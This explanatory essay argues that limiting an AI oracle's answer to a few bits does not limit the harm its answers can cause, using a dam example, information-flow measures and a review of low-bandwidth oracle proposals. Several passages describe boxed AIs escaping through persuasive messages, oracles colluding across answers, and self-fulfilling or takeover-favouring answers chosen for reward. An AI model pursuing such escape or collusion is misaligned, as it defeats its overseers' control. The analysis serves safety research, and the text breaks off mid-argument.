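# Why limiting the information in an AI's output does not limit its consequences

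## Answers, bits and consequences

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Somebody else decides what to do with the answers. The idea appeals to people who want the knowledge of a very capable AI without giving it the means to act. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a journal article on how to use and control oracles, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

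Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers, for instance by talking its controllers into giving it more control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise argues that a question-answering machine is an agent whose actions are its text outputs if the world persists from one question to the next. Even if such a machine aims only at accurate prediction, it has some incentive to make the future more predictable or to nudge its users toward easier questions.

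One response is to restrict the AI to a small fixed set of answers, at the extreme just "yes" or "no". Such a system is called a low-bandwidth oracle. The reasoning is that an AI that can say very little can do very little harm. Anyone who has to approve such a system needs to know whether limiting what it can say also limits the harm it can do.

### Counting the answers

The answer set is the list of all the answers the AI may give. Information theory measures in bits how much information an answer can convey. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Each further bit doubles the number of alternatives, so an answer from a set of N carries at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits: one bit for 2 answers, five for 32, ten for 1,024. This maximum assumes that all the answers were equally likely beforehand. If the listener could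 have guessed the answer with some confidence, it conveys less on average.

The maximum number of bits an answer can carry depends on how many answers are possible, not on how long they are. If an AI must choose between two forty-page emergency plans that engineers wrote last year, its choice carries at most one bit, even though it determines which forty pages of instructions will be used. Declining to answer counts as a further answer if the person asking can tell that the AI has declined, so a yes-or-no oracle that may also decline has three possible answers and can convey up to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58, bits.

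A message's meaning doesn't affect its bit count either, by design. The bit as a measure of information belongs to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which deals with transmitting messages accurately. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, a companion text to Shannon's theory, Weaver warned that two messages can contain exactly the same amount of information even when one is full of meaning and the other is nonsense. This is useful to an engineer designing a telephone line, which has to carry whatever people choose to say, but it means that someone judging whether an AI's answers are safe can't tell from the number of bits what the answers are about.

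### A dam, a river and one bit

Suppose a dam operator asks an AI each evening whether to open the gates that night. The answer set contains "open" and "stay closed", and the operator follows the answer. The chance of a flood on any given night is 2%. Opening the gates when no flood comes wastes water and costs 50 million. Keeping them closed in a flood costs 1,000 million. The other two combinations cost nothing.

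| | Flood (2%) | No flood (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gates open | 0 | 50 million |
| Gates closed | 1,000 million | 0 |

The operator is the receiver here, meaning the person, institution or machine that acts on the answer. A receiver could also be a committee that treats the answer as one opinion among several, or a motor wired directly to the AI's output. The answer has the same number of bits in each case, but its consequences can be entirely different.

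The consequences of an answer also depend on who else hears it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, modelled an AI as an oracle advising two rivals. In one of their examples, a treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and each player picks a place to search. A player who alone finds the treasure gets 1 and the rival gets 0; if both find it or both miss it, each gets a half. Without advice, each player expects a half. If the AI reveals the location to one player only, that player's expectation rises to three quarters. If it reveals the location to both, each still expects a half. The AI conveys exactly one bit about the treasure in either case, but that bit benefits a player only if the rival doesn't hear it.

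### What an answer causes

To speak of what an answer does, one needs a comparison. The causal effect of an answer is the difference in outcomes between giving that answer and giving another, or none, with everything else unchanged. On a night when a flood is coming, "open" leads to no loss and "stay closed" leads to a loss of 1,000 million, so swapping one for the other changes the outcome by 1,000 million. On a dry night the swap changes it by 50 million, in the opposite direction. (A comparison with no answer at all requires one more fact, namely what the operator does when nobody advises him.)

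The phrase "with everything else unchanged" matters because the dam's records can mislead. Suppose an AI forecasts floods perfectly. Over a thousand nights it answers "open" about twenty times, and a flood follows each time. On the other nights it answers "stay closed", and no flood follows. Somebody who knew nothing about rivers might read the log and conclude that the word "open" brings floods. Somebody who read only the accounts would find no losses after either answer, and might conclude that it hardly matters which one the AI gives. Both would be wrong, because they would be comparing different nights. To find the effect of an answer, they would need to compare what would happen after each answer on the same night.

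In causal modelling, do(open) means that an intervention sets the answer to "open", whatever the AI would have chosen. The underlying definition comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) states a version of it. A set of equations describes the situation, with one equation for each variable that depends on others. An intervention replaces the equation that normally fixes the variable of interest with a chosen value. The variable has an effect on an outcome if two different chosen values lead to different probabilities for that outcome, with the stated background conditions held fixed. At the dam, the intervention replaces the equation that determines the AI's answer from its forecast. The equations for the river and the operator stay the same, so do(stay closed) on a flood night still ends with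 closed gates and water coming over the top.

The forecast doesn't affect the dam's river, but forecasts do affect many other things that people would like to ask about. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy simulation in which an AI predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and customers hear the predictions. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the AI predicts. If a company would have made a profit of 6 and the AI predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. The prediction is wrong because announcing it raised the profit by 1.8.

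A limit on information restricts the number of available answers, but harm depends on what follows each one. If both costs at the dam were a thousand times larger, so that a wrong "stay closed" cost a trillion, the available answers and the chance of a flood would be the same, and the answer would still carry at most one bit. A ceiling on harm that depended only on the number of bits would have to hold for both sets of costs and for any larger ones, so no finite sum of money could serve. A usable ceiling must also depend on the stakes and the receiver, neither of which is a property of the AI's output.

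An oracle limited to two answers cannot argue with the operator, flatter him, or slip him software to run. But each night it can still use knowledge that other people lack to choose between two courses of action they have prepared.

### Why the question arises in formal safety work

Computer security researchers have spent more than forty years proving limits on what passes through a channel, and their central concept, noninterference, looks like a template for confining an AI. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wrote that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They modelled a computer system as a machine that changes state as users issue commands and shows each user some output. Noninterference holds if, for every sequence of commands, each member of the second group would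 see the same output if the first group's commands were removed. SRI, the research institute where the two worked, credits the concept with providing the formal basis for military multilevel security policies, which govern systems holding material at several levels of secrecy.

If the first group is the AI and the second is the rest of the world, noninterference describes a perfect box. It also connects information with causes, as a safety argument must. Tschantz and colleagues proved that, in a probabilistic version of the model, interference exists exactly when the protected inputs can have a causal effect, in Pearl's sense, on the visible outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. So if no information flows, the protected inputs have no effect on anything the observer sees. They also showed why people want proofs and not just tests. In their setting, the analyst can only feed a system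 inputs and watch some of its outputs, and no method that ever certifies noninterference can be sound, except in trivial cases.

Noninterference is now used for AI. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control which data an AI agent can reach and pass on, describes a design with machine-checked noninterference results. Those results hold within the design's own model, as such results have since 1982, when Goguen and Meseguer assumed that everything the system tells its users goes through the modelled output. They noted that users can presumably learn things in other ways, but did not try to describe those ways.

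An oracle, however, cannot both satisfy noninterference and be useful, because its purpose is to influence what somebody does. The requirement therefore has to loosen from "nothing gets through" to "not much gets through". Security researchers have tools for this too. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which applies such methods to AI agents, explains that the quantitative branch of the field measures how much information a system reveals instead of treating leakage as all or nothing. But the theorem about zero flow does not extend to small flows, because a small flow can still have a large effect. In the dam example, at most one bit gets through, and the effect is as large as the reservoir.

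Other formal work starts from the AI's effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification.

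They include a world model because, they argue, a verifier without one can establish only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas the properties people care about usually concern outcomes. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm can depend, in complicated ways, on diverse facts about the world, so inspecting the text alone will not settle it. A cap on bits has the same limitation because it constrains only the system's outputs.

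*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an oracle-like AI that returns the probability that a given statement is true. Before the system releases a number, a guardrail estimates how much more harm releasing it would cause than giving no prediction. If the difference passes a threshold, the system withholds the number. The size of the answer plays no part in this comparison.

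An inspector at the dam could confirm the one-bit limit in an afternoon by examining the cable from the AI to the control room. To show that the AI will not cause a loss of 1,000 million, she would need to model the river, the gates, and an operator who always follows the AI's answer.

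## Reading the proposal: an AI allowed only a few bits of answer

The idea of limiting an oracle to very short answers is more than a decade old. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) aims to define the problem of confining an AI, and proposes a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefit from it. The protocol allows only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. She has no reason to prefer either, so she asks the AI which to try first. If it picks the wrong one, the cure arrives three years late, as it would if she had guessed wrong. The answer also fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

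Only the point about hidden messages has to do with information. The damage is limited because the scientist plans to test the other cure if the first one fails, whatever the AI said. The answer to the dam operator's question also fits into one bit, but he can't go back and try the other answer after a flood.

Stuart Armstrong wrote *Thinking inside the box* with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Mattsson and colleagues conclude from it that isolating an AI as an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users' aims. Five years after that article, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke tried to design oracles that would be safe despite such a conflict. The low-bandwidth oracle is one of their two designs.

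### An oracle that wants to get out

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the AI may be arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about reward, and gets the highest possible reward by escaping from its box. They also assume that at least one of its possible outputs, which they label *e*, would eventually lead somebody to release it.

Their formal model is a very small Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent whose actions move it from one state to another and earn it rewards. The process starts just after a human asks a question. The AI can give one of the ordinary outputs *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>n</sub>, which lead to an end state, or *e*, which leads out of the box. Escape earns a higher reward than anything else, so the AI gives *e*.

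Nobody has to know what *e* is. It might be a bribe, a threat, or a useful-looking answer whose side effects lead to the AI's release much later. The evidence that such a message exists is thin. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle often persuaded a person playing the supervisor to let it out, but say it isn't clear how easily answers can manipulate people. The argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because a design that can contain an AI that knows such a message can also contain one that doesn't.

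Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to exclude *e* by letting the low-bandwidth oracle choose only from a list *L* in which no answer leads to escape. If the list contains just "yes" and "no", they think it highly unlikely that either word would get the AI released.

### Two reasons to trust the list

To keep *e* off the list, people can check the candidate answers and keep only those they know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. If the AI should be able to express answers in general, nobody can write them all down beforehand. For those cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating *K*, the size of the smallest "nefarious" message, and permitting only messages shorter than that.

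A checked list of answers is safe because people know what each answer would lead to, not because it carries little information. A short list is only easier to check, and the list could contain a million items if somebody had the patience to go through them. The dam's list has just two answers, but "stay closed" is right on 98% of nights and disastrous on the rest. An inspector can't approve or reject it without knowing which kind of night it is, and the operator is asking the AI because he doesn't know that himself.

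Only the length argument rests on information. There are 2<sup>K</sup> − 1 binary messages shorter than *K* bits, counting the empty one, so the rule limits an answer to slightly less than *K* bits of information. In one example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that people are confident about every message of up to 5 bits, but they don't say how anyone would arrive at that figure.

If *K* were 6, there would be 63 permitted messages, and a committee could examine all of them in a day, which is the checking argument again. If *K* were 100, there would be more than 10<sup>30</sup>, and the committee would need a general reason to believe that none of them could do harm. Their shortness is a fairly convincing reason if the message has to do all the persuading itself. Talking a guard into opening a door takes sentences, and 99 bits hold about twelve characters of ordinary text. But a receiver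 who already has his instructions, like the dam operator, only needs to hear which of them to carry out. One bit is enough to harm the valley, so *K* is 1, and the only permitted message is an empty one.

So *K* depends on who is listening, what they have asked and what they are ready to do, and it can't be worked out from the messages alone. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. One entrant proposed to get this number from the AI itself, by asking a low-bandwidth oracle how few bits it would need to do significant harm to humanity if it were malevolent. The entrant reasoned that the reply might set a safe limit, because if the oracle lied, people would probably not want to read any of its answers. But the people reading the reply can't tell whether the oracle is malevolent, and a malevolent one would have every reason to name a large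 number.

### Stocks, research projects and rewards

The list defines half of the question, and the AI's reward defines the other half. Suppose *L* is a list of companies on a stock exchange and the user wants to know which stock will do best over the next week. The user acts on the answer, watches the market for a week, and then pays the AI a reward of

R(*o*) = (|*L*| − r(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and r(*o*) is the final rank of the company the AI named. With 1,000 companies on the list, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the worst earns 0, and naming the 250th earns about 0.75. The answer carries at most about ten bits.

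The episode ends when the AI receives its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning the AI cares only about the reward for its next answer and not about the state of the world many questions later.

Many useful answers, unlike stock prices, are hard to check afterwards. If a foundation asks which of several research projects to fund and then funds only the one the AI names, it never finds out how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project picked at random and rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement can be entirely subjective. A clever enough AI would work out what the judges wanted without being told, so people could use it for goals that they recognise only when they see them.

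Armstrong used the example again in the contest, this time with a choice among a million AI safety projects, which takes almost 20 bits to specify. At that size neither safety argument is easy to make. Nobody has worked out the consequences of funding each of the million projects, and 20 bits is four times the paper's cautious limit. Subjective judging is also a problem. One entrant wanted an oracle to pick the passage of a safety proposal most worth studying, but conceded that it would look for apparent rather than actual insight. The reply was that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight.

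### Answers that come true because someone gave them

If the AI names a stock and investors rush to buy it, the price goes up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone hearing the answer. Failing that, they recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". To define this they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, which stands for the AI saying nothing. A question is top answer preserving if

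arg max E[R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅] = arg max E[R(*o*′)],

with *o*′ ranging over the list on both sides. The left side picks out the answer that would score best in a world where the AI had stayed silent. The right side picks out the answer that scores best when the AI really gives it. Hearing the answer may change the world, as long as it doesn't change which answer is best.

The proposal can fail when the AI's answer affects the outcome. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are competing for the top place, and the AI earns 1 if the company it names comes first. Without a prediction, Alder has a 60% chance and Birch 40%. Naming Alder raises its chance to 70%. Birch is smaller and its price jumps when people buy, so naming Birch raises its chance to 90%. The AI therefore names Birch and is right nine times out of ten, although Alder was more likely to win without a prediction. According to Armstrong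 and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where the AI can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. If the dam operator asked "Will the gates be open tonight?" and then did whatever the answer said, either answer would always be correct.

Mattsson and colleagues describe a similar problem for an AI meant to help defenders against attackers. If its advice gives the apparent defender enough information to sabotage the other side first, the two sides have swapped roles, and it is no longer clear whom the AI should help.

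The test for top answer preserving questions is a good one, but applying it again requires knowledge of effects, because we have to know how the world would respond to each answer. The test also protects only the accuracy of the answer. "Will there be a flood tonight?" passes easily because the forecast doesn't affect the river, but a wrong "no" still costs 1,000 million.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, gets rid of self-fulfilling answers by rewarding the AI only for answers that nobody reads. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. On all other occasions, the AI gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The AI therefore gains nothing by escaping, provided that nobody can tamper with the scoring, so its answers can be any length. The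 drawback is that they describe what would happen if nobody read them. In the simulation with the 26 companies, the error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The paper has no corresponding experiment with a low-bandwidth oracle.

### Floods don't count as escapes

In the formal model, every output except *e* leads to the same end state. Suppose the AI answers "stay closed", the flood comes, and the operator switches the AI off at midnight as planned. The AI gave a permitted answer and stayed in its box, so this outcome is safe in the model, where the only harm is escape.

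In this design, the reward, not the short list, has to make the answer a good one. An AI that understands the river and wants the reward for correct forecasts will say "open" on the right nights. But this relies on the AI's competence and motives, and the attraction of a short list was that one could use the AI without trusting either. A participant in the contest discussion objected to this style of argument, writing that it is not enough to observe that manipulation earns no reward and conclude that the AI won't manipulate. One needs a reason to think that training will produce an AI with the desired property, and a reward doesn't settle what the trained system will care about.

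Whether a short answer can let an AI escape depends on the question. One entrant proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle whether to release another AI that people were convinced was safe. A one-bit "yes" would let that AI out of its box. Another participant warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit," and pointed out that there was no obvious way to reward a correct answer.

### Adding answers up

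Several limited answers can together carry more information than the limit allows for one. If each answer comes from a set of *N*, *k* answers can carry up to *k* log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. If the oracles get their rewards only after both have answered, each can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if that message gets them released.

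No conspiracy is necessary if the user is willing to help. Any computer program is a string of zeros and ones, so a user who wants one from a yes-or-no oracle can ask whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on to the end. A one-kilobyte program takes 8,000 questions. The dam operator, who asks one question an evening, would need about 22 years to get it, while a machine asking a thousand questions a second would need eight seconds. An effective limit on information therefore has to cover the total over the system's life, and such a limit soon gets in the way of using the system.

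Armstrong and O'Rourke instead impose conditions on how people use the answers. Users should run one oracle, verify its answer, reward it and terminate it before starting the next. They should break a large question into small ones only if they can verify each part independently. No oracle should have a stake in rewards beyond its own episode, since one AI that plans across many questions is as dangerous as many AIs working together. The first two conditions rule out extracting the program bit by bit, unless the user can tell whether each bit is right without having the rest.

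Some contest entrants hoped to avoid this checking by running several oracles and trusting only the answers they agreed on. They reasoned that honest oracles would agree because there is one true answer. A commenter replied that lying oracles might also agree, because the same lie may benefit each of them most.

The conditions address collusion by removing the motive for it, so safety again depends on what the AI wants. The oracles could still send the dangerous ten-bit message, but the argument is that none of them now has a reason to send its half.

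The effects of an AI's answers can also accumulate without the answers forming a message. Suppose the water a dam holds back each night stays in the reservoir, which has room for ten more nights' worth. Every evening the operator asks whether a flood will come that night, the AI truthfully says no, and he keeps the gates closed. Each morning he verifies the answer and gives the AI its reward, and no reward carries over from one episode to the next. On the eleventh night the water flows over the top of the dam, even though there is no flood anywhere on the river and every answer was correct.

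### What people wanted to ask

The contest is the best record of what people would do with such an oracle. Following the paper, its rules required one run per episode, a stated length for each episode, a reward given by the end of the episode, and in general no second oracle working on the same problem. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, published in June 2020, split the low-bandwidth prize between two people. One of them, William_S, had proposed an oracle that criticises plans for building safe AI by choosing from a list of possible lines of thought. Judges would pursue its choice alongside a random one and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

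The other winner, Wei_Dai, proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in preparation. The answer would be a pair of coordinates anywhere on Earth and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search there and, if they found enough evidence, search the suspect more intrusively.

This takes roughly forty bits at minimum, because the Earth's land surface has about 1.5 trillion ten-metre squares. In another entry, the oracle would choose which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster, and any combination was allowed. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, the answer would be 1,000 bits long, enough for a line or two of plain text. Both entries technically fit the design, because the oracle chooses from a fixed set. But neither set is small, and the answers send the police to somebody's home or empty part of a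 city. An answer that changes nothing is not worth $350, so people evidently, and understandably, want answers that lead to large actions.

The most damaging objection, which won $150 for a participant called cousin_it, concerns oracles whose prediction periods overlap. If an oracle predicts a message that people will write next week, and a hostile AI has taken over by then, the hostile AI may be the one writing the message. If people next week are also reading predictions from the week after, such a message can be passed back week by week from much further in the future.

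This mainly threatens oracles that give long answers, but a milder version from the discussion applies to short ones. Suppose people write a list of possible actions, the oracle picks one, and judges later reward it according to the consequences. Suppose also that a hostile AI is about to appear and one action on the list would stop it. The oracle gets more reward by recommending a different action, because the hostile AI then wins and sets the reward to its maximum. The oracle doesn't have to compose anything, because people wrote all the options.

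Work on oracles still refers to the design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path, cites the 2012 and 2017 papers, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) cites the 2017 paper. But these citations are weak evidence that the design is used. The guardrail in the honest predictor of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues is closer to checking the list than to measuring the length of the items on it.

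One contest entry handled information more carefully than the paper had. Its author, Gurkenglas, started from a default distribution, a probability fixed for each answer before the oracle has any influence, rather than from a count of the possible answers. He required the oracle to prove to a simple checking program that it made no answer more than *c* times as likely as the default did. With *c* = 1 the oracle can decide only whether to answer at all, and every doubling of *c* gives it one more bit of influence. A limit of this kind can support a proof about harm only if we also assume that answers drawn at random from any sufficiently large part of the set are already safe, as Gurkenglas openly states.

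## Measuring what an answer carries and what it changes

Proving that a limit on information also limits harm requires measuring both. Communication theorists separated the two from the start. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver (1949) divided the problems of communication into three levels: how accurately symbols reach the receiver, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning affects the receiver's conduct. Shannon's theory deals with the first level, but people who live below a dam are concerned with the third, because their safety depends on what the dam's operator does.

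Weaver also argued that any limit the theory finds for signals applies to meaning and conduct too, because both depend on the signals that get through. A supporter of low-bandwidth oracles might quote this argument. It is correct, but the limit that carries over is a limit on variety. An AI with two possible answers can steer the operator into at most two courses of action on a given night, and the difference between their consequences could be as small as the price of a cup of tea or as large as a flooded valley.

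### What an answer carries

The measure that requires the least knowledge is log<sub>2</sub> N, where N is the number of permitted answers. Anyone who has the list of answers can compute it without knowing how the AI chooses among them. This fits Weaver's remark that information relates "not so much to what you do say, as to what you could say". For the dam, the measure is one bit because there are two permitted answers.

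Shannon entropy also takes account of how often the AI gives each answer. If Y is the answer and p(y) is the probability of a particular answer y, then

H(Y) = Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) log<sub>2</sub> (1/p(y)).

Suppose the dam's adviser forecasts floods perfectly and reports them truthfully. It answers "open" on 2% of nights, so the entropy of its answer is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits. A single "open" conveys log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.02), or about 5.64 bits, to someone who expects to hear it one night in fifty. A two-answer oracle can convey at most one bit per answer on average, but a rare answer can carry several times as much.

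Entropy measures how varied the answers are, which need not have anything to do with the river. An AI that tosses a fair coin every evening gives answers with an entropy of one bit, about seven times the truthful adviser's, and knows nothing about floods. Mutual information measures how much the answer reveals about something else. With X standing for whether a flood comes tonight,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

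where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once somebody has heard the answer. Before the operator asks, H(X) is 0.14 bits, which is small because he is already 98% sure that no flood will come. The truthful answer removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.14 bits. The coin removes none of it.

An adviser that always inverts the truth answers "stay closed" when a flood is coming and "open" when none is. Anyone who knows it does this can tell for certain from its answer whether there will be a flood, so its answer also carries 0.14 bits about the flood.

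A program can leak little information on average and still sometimes reveal an entire secret. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) compares two short programs that handle a secret number. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints a 1. The second always prints the last few binary digits. If the secret is 64 bits long, the first leaks about 8.2 bits on average and the second leaks 9, so the first looks slightly safer by this measure. But the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the remaining digits on the first try.

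Smith therefore proposed a measure that starts from the chance of a correct guess. The vulnerability of X is the probability of its likeliest value, V(X) = max<sub>x</sub> p(x), because an observer with one guess would choose that value. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, write the vulnerability after the observer has seen the output as

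V(X|Y) = Σ<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> p(x) p(y|x).

Min-entropy leakage is log<sub>2</sub> of the ratio V(X|Y)/V(X). By this measure, the program that sometimes prints the whole secret leaks about 61 bits, and the other program still leaks 9 bits.

At the dam, somebody who guesses "no flood" every night is right 98% of the time. Either the truthful or the inverting adviser raises that to 100%, so the min-entropy leakage is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.98), about 0.03 bits. The figure is so low because min-entropy leakage weights a missed flood and a false alarm equally. Kawamoto and colleagues also describe gain functions, which assign a value to each guess for each possible truth. The derivation in the next section uses them.

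Both mutual information and min-entropy leakage depend on how likely floods were in the first place. Capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value under any prior probabilities. There is one capacity for mutual information and another for min-entropy leakage. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, give a simple formula for the largest possible min-entropy leakage:

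log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> p(y|x).

For the truthful adviser the sum is 1 + 1, so the capacity is one bit. The mutual-information capacity is also one bit, and the adviser would reach both capacities if floods came on half of all nights. An inspector who doesn't trust the 2% flood estimate should therefore record one bit rather than 0.14. The same formula applies to an observer who wants to guess a fact derived from X that the system's designer never thought of.

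Kurri and colleagues warn against borrowing a measure from another field without tying it to a definite threat, because such measures can label clearly insecure systems as secure. Most of this work addresses the threat of an outsider learning a secret. At the dam, the worry is that an untrusted source controls the gates, not that the operator learns about the flood. *Quantification of integrity* (2014) describes a measure for this direction of flow, called contamination, which is the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. The paper calls it the dual of leakage, and it still measures how much information arrives, regardless of what the gates then do.

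### Measuring a single answer

The measures so far average over everything the AI might say, which suits a decision about whether to switch it on. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) considers someone who monitors a running system and wants to know how much one particular output revealed. The usual method subtracts the observer's uncertainty after the output from their uncertainty before it, which can give a negative result.

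Suppose an adviser says "open" before every flood and also on an equal number of dry nights. When the operator hears "open", the chance of a flood rises from 2% to 50%. His uncertainty rises from 0.14 bits to a full bit, because he can no longer be confident either way. The usual method therefore gives a leakage of −0.86 bits for that night, even though the warning is very useful to him.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using one probability distribution both to represent the belief that guides an observer's action and to judge how well that action does. They separate the two uses and judge both the old and the new action by the best information available after the output. At the dam, this means using the 50% chance of a flood for both plans. Keeping the gates closed, as the operator would have done without the warning, has an expected cost of 500 million, while opening them has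 an expected cost of 25 million. The value of the warning is now positive, at 475 million.

### What an answer changes

The basic measure of effect is the difference in expected loss between two answers when an intervention sets each of them:

Δ(y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>0</sub>) = E[loss | do(y<sub>1</sub>)] − E[loss | do(y<sub>0</sub>)].

Forcing the answer "open" on a random night carries a 98% chance of wasting 50 million, so the expected loss is 49 million. Forcing "stay closed" carries a 2% chance of losing 1,000 million, an expected loss of 20 million. The difference is 29 million. Alternatively, y<sub>0</sub> can stand for no answer at all. The operator then keeps the gates closed, because that has the lower expected loss, 20 million a night.

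For a larger answer set, the summary figure is the largest difference in expected loss between any two answers. This is the highest expected loss in the set minus the lowest, so finding it doesn't require comparing every pair, of which a set of 1,024 answers has more than half a million.

Expected loss leaves out how the losses are spread. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that a difference in means does not reflect changes in the rest of the distribution. A fixed fee of 20 million a night has the same mean as a 2% chance of losing 1,000 million, but no village has to evacuate because of a fee. It therefore helps to name an event E and report the change in its probability:

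P(E | do(y<sub>1</sub>)) − P(E | do(y<sub>0</sub>)).

If E is water coming over the top of the dam, its probability is 2% after "stay closed" and zero after "open", a change of two percentage points.

All of these figures average over wet and dry nights, and the average can hide an effect completely. Janzing and colleagues give an example with three binary variables, in which Y is 1 exactly when X and Z differ. If X and Z are independent fair coin tosses, setting X doesn't change the overall probabilities of Y, even though X decides the value of Y once Z is fixed. Suppose, similarly, that floods came on half of all nights and either mistake at the dam cost 100 million. Forcing "open" and forcing "stay closed" would each have an expected loss of 50 million, so the difference between them would be zero, even though the answer would decide each night whether the loss was zero or 100 million.

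Someone assessing an AI that can forecast the river should therefore compute the effect separately for each circumstance the AI might recognise. With the original costs, the size of the effect averages 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 50 = 69 million across flood nights and dry nights. An AI that knows what the river will do can gain or lose this much for the operator, on average, by its choice of answer.

### Five advisers at the dam

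Both kinds of measure can now go side by side. The operator follows every answer, as before.

| Adviser | Entropy of the answer | Mutual information with the flood | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gates stay closed) | – | – | 20 million |
| Tells the truth | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| Inverts the truth | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 69 million |
| Always answers "open" | 0 | 0 | 49 million |
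| Always answers "stay closed" | 0 | 0 | 20 million |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 34.5 million |

The truthful adviser and the inverting adviser have all the same information figures, including capacity and min-entropy leakage, but their costs differ by 69 million a night. They differ because the operator always does what he is told. If he knew that the adviser inverted the truth, he could do the opposite and lose nothing. Mutual information measures how much an ideal listener could learn from an answer, but the cost depends on what the actual listener does with it.

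Knowledge of the river still affects the cost. An AI that always gives the same answer can't cost more than 49 million a night on average, but the inverting adviser costs 69 million because it gives the wrong answer every night. No fixed answer brings the cost below 20 million, while the truthful adviser brings it to zero. Knowing about the flood therefore lets a helpful adviser save 20 million a night compared with the best fixed answer, and lets a harmful one add 20 million compared with the worst.

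An AI that always answers "open" conveys no information, because its answer is known in advance. It still costs the operator 29 million a night more than having no adviser, or about 10.6 billion a year, because he obeys it every time. This is consistent with the theorem of Tschantz and colleagues that zero flow means zero effect, since the theorem concerns the effect of the protected inputs. Here the protected input would be the AI's forecast, which has no effect on gates that open every night regardless. An AI that always answers "stay closed" also conveys no information, but it costs nothing extra because the operator would have kept the gates closed anyway.

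At the other extreme, suppose an AI prints a million random digits. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the information in a decimal digit as about 3.32 bits, so the printout has an entropy of about 3.3 million bits. The entropy is the same whether the printout goes into a drawer, where it has no effect, or the operator takes the first digit as an instruction about the gates, which could cause a flood.

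### Exchanging "harmless" and "catastrophic"

A more general argument shows why refining the information measures cannot turn them into measures of harm. Suppose an AI can answer "yes" or "no", and the outcome is then either harmless or catastrophic. A catastrophe costs 1,000 million. Its probability is 1% after "yes" and 2% after "no". If nobody consults the AI, the outcome is harmless.

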